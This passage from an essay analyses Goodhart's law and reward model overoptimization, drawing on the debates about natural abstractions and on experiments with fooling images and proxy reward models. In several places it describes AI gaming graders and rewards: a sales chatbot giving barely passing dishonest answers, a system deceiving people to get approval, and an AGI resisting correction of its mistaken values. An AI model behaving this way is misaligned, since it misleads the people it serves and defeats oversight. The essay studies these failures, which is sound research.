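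The difference between the learned concept and the intended one appears only in cases where features that usually occur together separate, so more examples of the usual kind would not reveal it. A search for the highest score is good at finding such cases. If a learned score relies mostly on positive emotion, the system can raise it by increasing positive emotion at the expense of the concept's other features. The result could be an extreme solution that lies both in a region with few examples and at the concept's boundary.

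Alexander thinks the problem is worse for morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might convert all matter into nervous tissue that feels euphoria, which a religious believer would find abominable. He compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. A person who wants to follow two moral systems can't follow both once they diverge, so even a single person's judgements may give no answer.

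Few utilitarians would recognize that plan as what they want, and some moral disagreements might shrink with further thought. Still, the train lines describe a different problem from the one in the essay's title. Going further along one train line takes a traveler further from the other destination, but people with very strong arms usually have quite a good grip, even if the strongest arm and the strongest grip belong to different people.

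### What imperfect correlation costs

Alexander took the title from *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay by Gregory Lewis, who wrote as Thrasymachus. Lewis asks why the tallest basketball players are not the best, even though height helps. He explains that skill also depends on other things, and so few people are extremely tall that the group is unlikely to include anyone who is outstanding at everything else. Far more people are merely very tall, and some of them are outstanding in those other ways. This explanation holds even if too much height does no harm.

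The same thing happens with any learned score that is imperfectly correlated with the true value. For normally distributed quantities with correlation $r$, an option whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true value $rz$ standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.9 and a score 4 deviations up, the expected value is 3.6 deviations up. The true value varies around that figure with a standard deviation of

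$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

so it lies between about 2.7 and 4.5 in 95% of cases, and the chance that it is below average is practically zero.

Harder search does not change this. The best of 10,000 options by true value would be about 3.85 standard deviations above average. Choosing by the score instead gives an expected true value of about 3.47, which is 90% of the best possible. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the system would get half of the possible gain, and more search would still increase the value. Lewis likewise concludes that the option with the highest estimate remains the best bet, although it is probably not the best option.

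Imperfect correlation alone therefore reduces the benefit but does no harm. This calculation assumes, however, that the relation between score and value is the same at every score.

### When the relation changes

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

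| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | High scores lie where the usual relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in storms beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure without affecting the goal | A teacher changes the grades |
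| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure for its own ends | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The basketball case is an example of the regressional variant. When this is the only problem, selecting on the proxy still does better on the goal than not selecting at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation, which estimates values among known points, and the extremal variant to extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply outside the known range.

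Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant further. In some cases the learner's model is too simple, but the error is too small to notice in the range it has seen. Suppose an amount $x$ of some property has a true value of $x - x^2/20$, but the learner saw only amounts between 0 and 2 and settled on $x$ as its score. Over that range the correlation between score and true value is above 0.999. The true value peaks at $x = 10$, then falls to 0 at $x = 20$ and −15 at $x = 30$, while the score keeps rising. This result is far worse than in the earlier case, where the correlation was 0.9, so a high correlation on ordinary examples does not protect against failure at extreme values.

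In other cases the learned relation is right for the range of the training data, but a different one holds outside it. Wind speed, for example, follows a different pattern above a certain layer of the atmosphere, and better measurement near the ground would not reveal this. A search that enters a region with little data could run into either problem.

Causal failures can occur with ordinary options. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so longer answers may be better on average, and a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative, and the padded answer can still be a familiar kind of text. Similarly, happiness usually causes smiles, but a system could produce them in some other way.

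### Heavy-tailed errors

Even if errors have nothing to do with true value, they can cancel the benefit of selection if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

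$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

The table compares the effects of two kinds of independent error when the true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It gives the expected true value of options with a given score. The first error follows a bell curve of the same shape, so it is light-tailed. The second is heavy-tailed, with $P(X > x) = 1/x^3$ when $x$ is at least 1.

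| Score | Expected true value, light-tailed error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When the error has light tails, a very high score usually means that both the value and the error are high. When the error has heavy tails, an enormous error is much more likely than an enormous value, so nearly all the top-scoring options have ordinary value and a huge error. Kwa and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected value returns to the average.

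That outcome is only as good as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when overoptimizing is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They find that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If high-error options are bad in themselves, as a stripped room is, selecting for them leaves people worse off than choosing at random would.

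Heavy tails also make KL divergence, the usual measure of optimization pressure, misleading. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, suppose a system changes its behavior so that errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 for picking the better of two answers, so a limit on the divergence would do little to prevent the change.

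Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, for heavy-tailed scores on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers from a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's results on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to cause this kind of failure. However, they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors.

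Researchers have nevertheless seen true quality fall as reward models' scores rise. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on true value, whereas their reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume independence. They give a counterexample showing that those results can fail with only slight dependence. The true value again follows a bell curve with variance 1. Options with a value between −1 and 1 have a bell-shaped error with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value.

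To score 10, an excellent option needs a true value of 10, which happens less than once in $10^{23}$ tries. An ordinary option needs an error of about 10, which happens roughly once in a few million. Practically every option with a score of 10 is therefore ordinary, with a true value of at most 1, and even much higher scores do not raise the expected value above 1. An honesty score would behave like this if it were accurate for very honest answers but occasionally very wrong about mediocre ones.

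### The form of the premise that survives

A more defensible version of the fourth premise is that strong optimization of a learned value tends to select options at extremes or in regions with few examples if the score keeps rising beyond its examples, or if it omits something that competes for the same resources. The result is bad if the score's errors on those options are large enough to outweigh their real advantages. The premise is too strong if it means that optimization by itself favors unclear cases.

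A concept's graded structure alone does not show that a learned score for it will fail under optimization. A tidiness score could be as graded as any human concept and still peak at the prototype. A score for a sharply defined property can also fail, as a count of smiling faces would even if everyone agreed on what a face was. Whether a score fails depends on how it behaves on the options that the system using it can reach.

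Boundary cases still matter when a learned value limits the pursuit of another goal. Suppose a company tells a sales chatbot to sell as much as possible while a classifier blocks dishonest answers. If slightly misleading answers sell better, the chatbot will learn to give answers that barely pass, much like the robot that stops at (1, 1). These answers may be ordinary sales talk, well within the range of the training examples, and people will disagree about whether they are honest.

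## Whether unclear boundaries make a concept unsafe as a goal

The sales chatbot acts at the boundary of "honest" because its real goal is to sell. A system whose only goal was honesty would have no such reason to act there, so the unclear boundary might do no harm. Researchers in AI alignment have argued about this for years, mostly in online essays and the comments under them.

### A precise cluster with a blurred edge

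The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a concept can be precise even if its boundary is not. Another researcher, Charlie Steiner, doubted that the phrase "human values" picks out any one thing, and pointed out that having a word for something doesn't guarantee that it exists. Wentworth answered that people who had long lived among trees, isolated from everyone else, would surely have a word for trees. Children also learn such words from very few examples, which they could hardly do unless they already divided the world up in roughly the right way.

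Steiner then asked whether an acorn is a tree, or a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag, or a log with its bark stripped off. He expected some culture to disagree with Wentworth about at least two such cases, and Wentworth to give different answers himself in a different context.

Wentworth thought these were the wrong questions. His example was a cluster of points that follow a bell curve with mean 3.55 and variance 2.08. A million measurements would pin down the mean to within about 0.003, but a point halfway between this cluster and a similar one next to it would be as ambiguous as before. The cluster can be described precisely even if some points can't be sorted. In the same way, he argued, the question of what a person wants may not always have an answer, but a system that aimed at the real pattern behind that person's values would still be perfectly aligned.

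This depends on the idea of a natural abstraction, a summary of the world that very different learners would all find useful. *Natural Abstractions* summarizes the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Wentworth's test for a real pattern is whether it supports prediction. If examining a few trees teaches someone general facts about trees, the word "tree" corresponds to something outside that person's head.

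### Several patterns for one word

Steiner accepted that trees exist, but did not accept that human usage singles out one pattern. An AI system that has found its own patterns still has to match them to what people say. The match depends on the designers' choices, such as how abstract they assume human concepts to be, and when there are few examples, different choices lead to different categories. The designers also can't just keep whichever method learns human values best, because judging that already requires a standard that refers to human values.

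Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI systems might resemble the brain, illustrates the difficulty with a system that could learn either "don't mislead people" or "don't get caught misleading people". Both are real patterns, and both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. Byrnes expects a system to learn the second first because it is more directly connected to how people react.

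Wentworth answers that people revise their ideas of what they value as they learn more, and that the right target is whatever they are revising towards. This is convincing for trees, since someone with a poor concept of a tree will make poor predictions and can correct it. It is less clear what would correct a poor concept of harm. Someone could predict everything that happens to a slave and still think slavery is fair. Hart's toy car example raised a similar problem, because the council had to decide how much quiet to give up and could not find the answer by studying cars.

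Some concepts may also be more natural than others. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that the abstractions a system forms depend on its senses, so a system without the right sensors would never form a concept of blue. *Reply To: "Take 4"*, a response to Steiner's complaint that there are too many natural abstractions, proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning methods favor it. On this view, "tree" could be very natural and "harm" only somewhat. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are.

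### Decisions at the boundary

A later commenter suggested that an AI might be unsafe even if natural abstractions exist, because avoiding disaster might depend on details such as whether a palm is a tree, or whether a copse counts as full of trees. The reply was that words point to clusters, and that definitions are a crude way of carving those clusters up. The commenter answered that most of the risk of misalignment probably lies at the boundaries of the clusters, and that definitions were not the main worry. The exact position and width of a learned cluster vary a little with the training data. This hardly affects the description of the cluster, but every action that depends on the category requires a line somewhere, and some cases would fall on the other side of that line if the data were different. The commenter added that people misunderstand each other in much the same way, and that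 boundary cases are hard to learn from data or to test.

The commenter also suspected, without working it out, that having many dimensions makes this worse. A simple calculation supports the suspicion. In a ball with $d$ dimensions, the share of the volume that lies within 5% of the radius from the surface is

$$1 - 0.95^d$$

which is about 10% for $d = 2$ and 99.4% for $d = 100$. Real examples don't fill a space evenly, so the true share could be much smaller. Still, a concept with many relevant properties can have far more edge than a drawing of it on paper suggests.

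Treating concepts as clusters explains why definitions fail, but a forester ordered to spare the trees still has to decide whether to cut the saplings. A system could leave them standing because it is uncertain whether they count as trees, but that would require a separate rule for doubtful cases, which isn't part of the cluster.

The commenter's stronger claim, that most of the risk is at boundaries, does not follow. A search for the highest score does not generally favor unclear cases, and the example of the smiling faces shows that it can fail far from any boundary. But Wentworth's precise cluster does not prevent such failures. In the example of the tidy rooms, both clusters had exact means and variances, yet the robot went to the prototype under one score and far outside the cluster under another. A system that aims at a pattern needs a rule for using the pattern to rank options, and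 an exact description of the pattern does not supply that rule.

### Categories that depend on values

Yudkowsky objects that, for some categories, no study of the outside world will find the right cluster. His example is deadly poison, which seems easy to define by experiment as a substance that causes death when given to a person. But suppose one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys nearly all of the brain, though a hospital keeps the body breathing. Both destroy an organ, but most people would call only the second one deadly, because they care much more about the brain.

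Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what someone values. Harder cases lie between the two poisons. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Scans could show the state of her brain but not which facts about it mattered. Yudkowsky thinks most things people value for their own sake are unnatural categories. When people ask whether constant electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure center is "true happiness", they are largely asking whether it is good.

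A category can become unnatural when someone makes it a goal. People who wonder whether an odd object is a paperclip can try to clip some paper with it, and little depends on the answer. Someone who valued paperclips for their own sake would have to decide whether molecule-sized ones count, and trying to clip paper with them wouldn't settle the question. A commenter on the argument explained that people choose everyday categories to suit the things around them and can choose new categories when new things turn up. A goal, however, has to cover things that don't exist yet, because the system pursuing it may be the one to make them.

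Yudkowsky argues that having the system ask people whether something counts doesn't avoid the problem of unclear boundaries, because "ask", "me" and "say yes" are also categories with boundaries. A system could get its "yes" from a person it had deceived, or from something it had built to resemble that person.

The best reply is that human values are also facts about the world. Wentworth discusses this disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), where Yudkowsky answered that human values are "heavily reflective concepts", meaning that their boundaries depend on what goes on inside the person who uses them. A commenter replied that human behavior depends on the same internal facts. A system that predicts people well would therefore probably represent their values, including the gap between what they do and what they would like to want. It would not need to share those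 values to learn them, just as an outsider can learn what a foreign cook considers delicious without enjoying the food.

So the claim that the human boundary of "deadly" cannot be learned is too strong. A system could not find it by studying only chemicals and organs, but it could find much of it by also studying people. It could not find the part that people have not settled, as in the Schiavo case.

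### Knowing a concept and acting on it

Yudkowsky also warned against what he called magical categories, simple words that designers expect to specify all the behavior they want. He compared this to the early hope that a neural network could learn chess just by studying winning and losing games. By the 2020s, neural networks trained this way played chess well, which critics take as a sign that he underestimated learning from examples in general. The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked a language model about the tiny molecular smiles that were supposed to fool a trained system, and its answer did not treat them as what people want.

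Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that a model trained to give answers people rate highly would give this answer regardless of what it would do with real power. Turner's side can fairly respond that the model had to learn where people draw the line to earn high ratings, and that the original argument suggested examples would not teach it that. The exchange therefore counts against Yudkowsky on whether models can learn the concept, but it doesn't settle how a model would act on it.

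A system can represent human values in order to predict people while something else determines its choices, just as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without any urge to kill. Returning to the discussion a year and a half later, Wentworth granted that an AI might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but expected it to use the concept very differently from people. He also described an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by working out which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points, without using the questions' meaning.

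That AI is deliberately far-fetched, and Wentworth's best guess is that real systems will share many human concepts. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. If human concepts did not carry over at all, he would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. Yudkowsky thinks more of their disagreement may be about whether present training methods can reliably direct an AI at any goal its builders choose, even one it represents well. Wentworth doubts they disagree about that, since he does not expect present methods to achieve this either.

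Language models already show a small version of the gap. Xu and colleagues noted that when a model writes ordinary text, it does not necessarily use the concepts that researchers can read from its internal states. Better knowledge of what people mean removes one cause of failure and makes it possible to base the system's choices on that knowledge, but someone still has to design the system to do so.

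### Holding a value and maximizing a grade

Turner thinks much of the worry comes from imagining the wrong kind of system. In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would *evaluate* as hard work.

At first both boys study. As the second one gets smarter, he notices flaws in his mother's judgement. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the gym slightly higher. Eventually he discovers that a strange scribble on a blackboard would make her rate a plan 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, so he sets out to draw it. The first boy has no use for the scribble, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

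Turner calls the second arrangement grader optimization. The fault lies in aiming only at high grades, because a system that does so will look for the grader's errors, however few there are. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a system as intelligent as the one it grades.

Choosing among options always involves some of this danger. If several plans are equally good and a person's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking of 5 plans is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 10,000 by about 3.9. Turner accepts that people make such mistakes, but someone comparing five ideas for a day out with a brother is not searching every possible plan for the one that produces the strongest feeling of "fun". People's values also influence which plans they consider, and someone who values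 fun with a brother has no reason to look for ways to misjudge it.

He concludes that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. Someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds, while a system whose goal was a high estimate of the number of diamonds might make none.

Byrnes answered that this hides the conflict. The programmer and the AI each have their own concept of a diamond. If the two diverge, the AI will see a clever new way to make diamonds where the programmer sees an exploited loophole, and no part of the AI will be trying to fool any other part. Another critic noted that a system with slightly wrong values of its own would not manipulate a grader, but might compete with people for resources.

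Both replies seem right. Turner has shown that an agent need not attack its own concept, which removes one reason to require a perfect concept, but he has not shown that a system will have the right one. How much error is tolerable also depends on the concept. For example, a buyer who wanted pink diamonds might accept white ones, but someone who valued happiness and freedom would not accept happiness alone.

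The argument also applies to less of current practice than it may appear to. Turner objects to systems that aim at high grades, but not to using grades in training, which may produce a system with quite different aims. Best-of-n sampling, however, picks the answer with the highest grade, so it will favor answers that the reward model overrates even if the language model that wrote them does not aim at high grades.

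### Human flourishing as the goal

Byrnes (2023) makes a proposal that uses all of these arguments in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can, that learns in ways similar to the brain. One part of the system builds a model of the world. Another part gives each thought a valence, a number for how appealing the thought is, and the system acts on the most appealing thoughts.

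He starts with a person whose greatest idol says that the moon is awesome. The person becomes a moon enthusiast who collects moon-themed trading cards and would fight a villain trying to blow up the moon. The designers of an AGI could do something similar on purpose. Once the system had learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, they would find the internal activity that corresponds to it and give it a very high valence. They might set the valence of everything else to zero.

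In the simple version of his model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average over its parts:

$$V = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the valence of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the thought involves it. If only "human flourishing" has a valence above zero, plans differ only in how strongly they activate that one concept. A great deal then depends on how the activation works. Suppose it is the average of three associations: health, freedom and enjoyment. A pleasant city has 0.8 of each and scores 0.8. A population of healthy people on a powerful drug has 1 for health and 0 for freedom. If enjoyment cannot go above 1, this plan scores at most 0.67 and the city wins. If the drug can push enjoyment to 5, it scores 2. The boundary of "flourishing" is equally vague in both cases.

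The plan looks most promising on Wentworth's view. If flourishing is a natural abstraction, the AGI's concept should be close to the human one, and the designers mainly have to find it. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) describes a related strategy of looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirecting the AI's search towards it. Wentworth wants a much better theory of abstraction first, so that researchers can be sure what they have found. Byrnes sees the same need, because the activity in an AGI when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might stand for a person saying those words. An AGI that valued this would try to produce such speech instead of flourishing.

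On Steiner's view, even careful checks would leave several candidates that fit everything people have said about flourishing, and the edit would select one of them even though no one had grounds for choosing it over the others. Yudkowsky's view suggests a worse result. People use their own reactions to decide what counts as "flourishing", and an AGI without those reactions would decide differently as soon as new technology offered unfamiliar options.

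Turner's argument implies that the AGI would at least not deceive itself, and Byrnes agrees on this point. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon, because their current values are about the real moon and the false belief does nothing for it. A commenter objected that people do this constantly. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their arms look muscular, and some groups avoid every argument and call it harmony. Someone who already mistakes the paper for the moon will defend the paper and judge any proposed correction by the values that need correcting. So if the designers pick the wrong concept, the same mechanism that keeps the AGI from deceiving itself could keep them from fixing the mistake.

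Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan. In a later essay, he describes a dilemma about how long to keep shaping an AI's desires. If training continues indefinitely, the desires fit the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. For instance, a system rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get it. If the designers stop early, the desires rest on a concept that keeps changing as the system learns. His example is whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Some of what people associate with helpfulness supports doing so, and some counts against it. A person would think it over and notice how each answer felt. The AGI would have to decide in some other way, and Byrnes cannot say how.

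Byrnes suspects that people overlook this problem because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". When they ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their whole moral sense, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. Commenters replied that language models already extend human moral judgement to unfamiliar cases rather well. One guessed that Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, would agree with Byrnes's considered judgements more closely than most people would. Byrnes answered that such models learned by imitating people, whose writing includes plenty of science fiction, and that he expects imitation to matter less in future systems. The success of language models is therefore good evidence about systems built on them, but weaker evidence about the brain-like AGI his plan is for.

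A sharper concept would avoid the dilemma, but Byrnes knows of none that would stay sharp in every future an AGI could bring about, be safe for it to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other, hostile AIs. Researchers disagree about how bad the result would be if an AGI pursued a vague one. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a gradual drift, or a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more drastic failures, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

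## Results of optimizing against learned judges of value

Byrnes's plan is for systems that do not exist yet, but researchers and companies have already run strong searches against narrower learned scores. Some of these searches ended at extreme solutions or in sparse regions, but there is also a well-documented tendency towards the most typical answers.

### Images that fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures to get high scores from image classifiers. One classifier had learned 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs, from 1.3 million photographs. Another had learned handwritten digits. A program kept the highest-scoring picture for each category, changed one of them at random, and kept the new version for any category where it scored higher than the current picture.

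When the program changed pixels one by one, the digit classifier soon gave 99.99% confidence to pictures that looked like television static. The photograph classifier was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was 22%, although pictures for 45 categories reached 99%. When the program instead built pictures out of regular patterns, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs, but people could not tell what most of the pictures were supposed to be.

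The patterned pictures contained some features of their categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A picture scores well if it contains the features that distinguish its category from the other 999, even if it lacks nearly all the other features of that category. Many pictures also repeated one element, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the score often dropped a little.

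These pictures are extreme solutions in a sparse region, not boundary cases, since nobody who saw the orange and blue pattern would argue about whether it was a starfish. The classifier's last step compares the categories only with each other, like the formula that classified a 1,000 kg animal as a dog, so it could not reject them all. The drawing method did not cause the failure, because it had also been used on a website where people chose which pictures to breed, and there it produced pictures that both people and the classifier could recognize.

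The researchers then retrained the digit classifier with the fooling pictures as a category of their own. It learned to recognize those pictures, but the program kept finding new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. The experiment tested image categories such as starfish, not values, and its classifiers are old and small by current standards. It still shows the mechanism unusually clearly, since anyone can look at the pictures that fooled the classifiers.

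### The rise and fall of true quality

Errors in a language model's answers are harder to see, and paying people to judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

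The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is roughly how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values differ by method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Beyond $d = 4$, the chosen answers are worse than answers picked at random. Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it to $d = 4$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million.

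Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A larger language model wrote better answers before optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards.

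One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy chose.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado, with winds full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
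| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages, but this example is useful because the answers are readable. The tornado answer is simply wrong, and is neither a boundary case nor very strange text. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is itself a flawed judge of riddles.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, as answers leave the range the proxy learned from. The regressional variant alone would only have slowed the rise. This is a reasonable inference from the shape of the curves, but they did not measure how unusual the chosen answers were.

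### What later work added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, even though they have no separate score to exploit. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature the models were exploiting.

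Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of human data. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the answers are unrelated to each other. They prove that the average gain in quality is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

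where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given question. The second limit has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average, and the best of $2pM$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean.

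The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 8,192 candidate answers for each of 128 new questions. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. One based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is clearly very slow. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

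The theory assumes that answers are unrelated, which is odd for a theory about learned concepts, because a concept is useful when we can learn about similar cases from one case. The theory's good fit suggests that the proxies generalized less than one would hope. Under this theory, the limit comes from regions with little data and would exist even if every comparison had an obvious right answer.

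### Errors among the best answers

A reward model makes mistakes about bad, mediocre and excellent answers, but these mistakes do not matter equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace overoptimization to errors among the highest-scoring answers. Their argument starts with answers whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a learned score that is spread the same way but may put the answers in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of an answer with score $s$ by a factor proportional to $e^{s/\lambda}$. If $q(s)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $s$, the average quality after training is

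$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\,e^{s/\lambda}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\lambda}\,ds}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization, and the exponential then puts nearly all the weight on scores close to 1. The KL divergence depends only on $\lambda$, so we can compare different kinds of error at the same optimization pressure. The table shows the formula's results for a perfect score, a score that reverses the ranking of the better half of the answers, and a score that reverses the ranking of the worse half. Unoptimized answers have an average quality of 0.50.

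| KL divergence | Perfect score | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Both faulty scores put half of the answers in the wrong order. Errors in the worse half hardly matter once optimization is strong, but errors in the better half produce the familiar pattern in which true value rises and then falls as optimization increases. A test that averages accuracy over all answers would not show this difference.

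The researchers found such errors in rubrics, the written lists of grading criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also served as the gold judge. The first version of the rubrics matched the judge's choice on 66% of pairs of weaker answers, but only 40% of pairs of stronger answers. Because ties counted as mistakes, the 40% means that the rubrics often could not separate two good answers, not that they did worse than guessing. Refining the rubrics by comparing several pairs of excellent answers raised accuracy on the stronger pairs to between 48% and 49%. Models trained on the refined rubrics also improved for longer before their quality fell.

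The edge here is the top of the quality scale, where examples are sparse because a model rarely writes excellent answers unaided. It might also contain boundary cases, since experts who easily agree that an answer is bad may disagree about which of two excellent ones is better. With a single gold judge, the experiment can't separate these two explanations. In the theory, the score depends only on quality, so it leaves out cases where padding raises an answer's score without changing its quality.

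### Convergence on typical answers

Optimization can lead toward typical cases as well as away from them, and training often makes a chatbot's text more typical. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a chatbot may give the same pun about coffee getting mugged each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, to people's preference for familiar text.

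One study took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and measured the probability that a language model assigned to each answer before any training on preferences. Raters tended to call the more probable answer more helpful. This fits older findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Some of the preference could also be sound judgement about quality, because more probable text may be clearer, and equally correct answers can differ in usefulness.

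The consequence for training follows from a short calculation. Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of answer $y$ and $v(y)$ its true value, and suppose the reward is $v(y) + t \log p(y)$, where $t$ is how much raters favor typical text. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to

$$p(y)^{1+t/\lambda}\; e^{v(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With a small preference for the familiar ($t = 0.5$) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent on $p$ is 6, and the probabilities become 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

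One would expect this from a score that peaks at the prototype, like the robot's closeness score for tidy rooms. But text can converge on typical wording without converging on clear cases of honesty or kindness, because a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry for your loss" is highly predictable whether or not the speaker means it.

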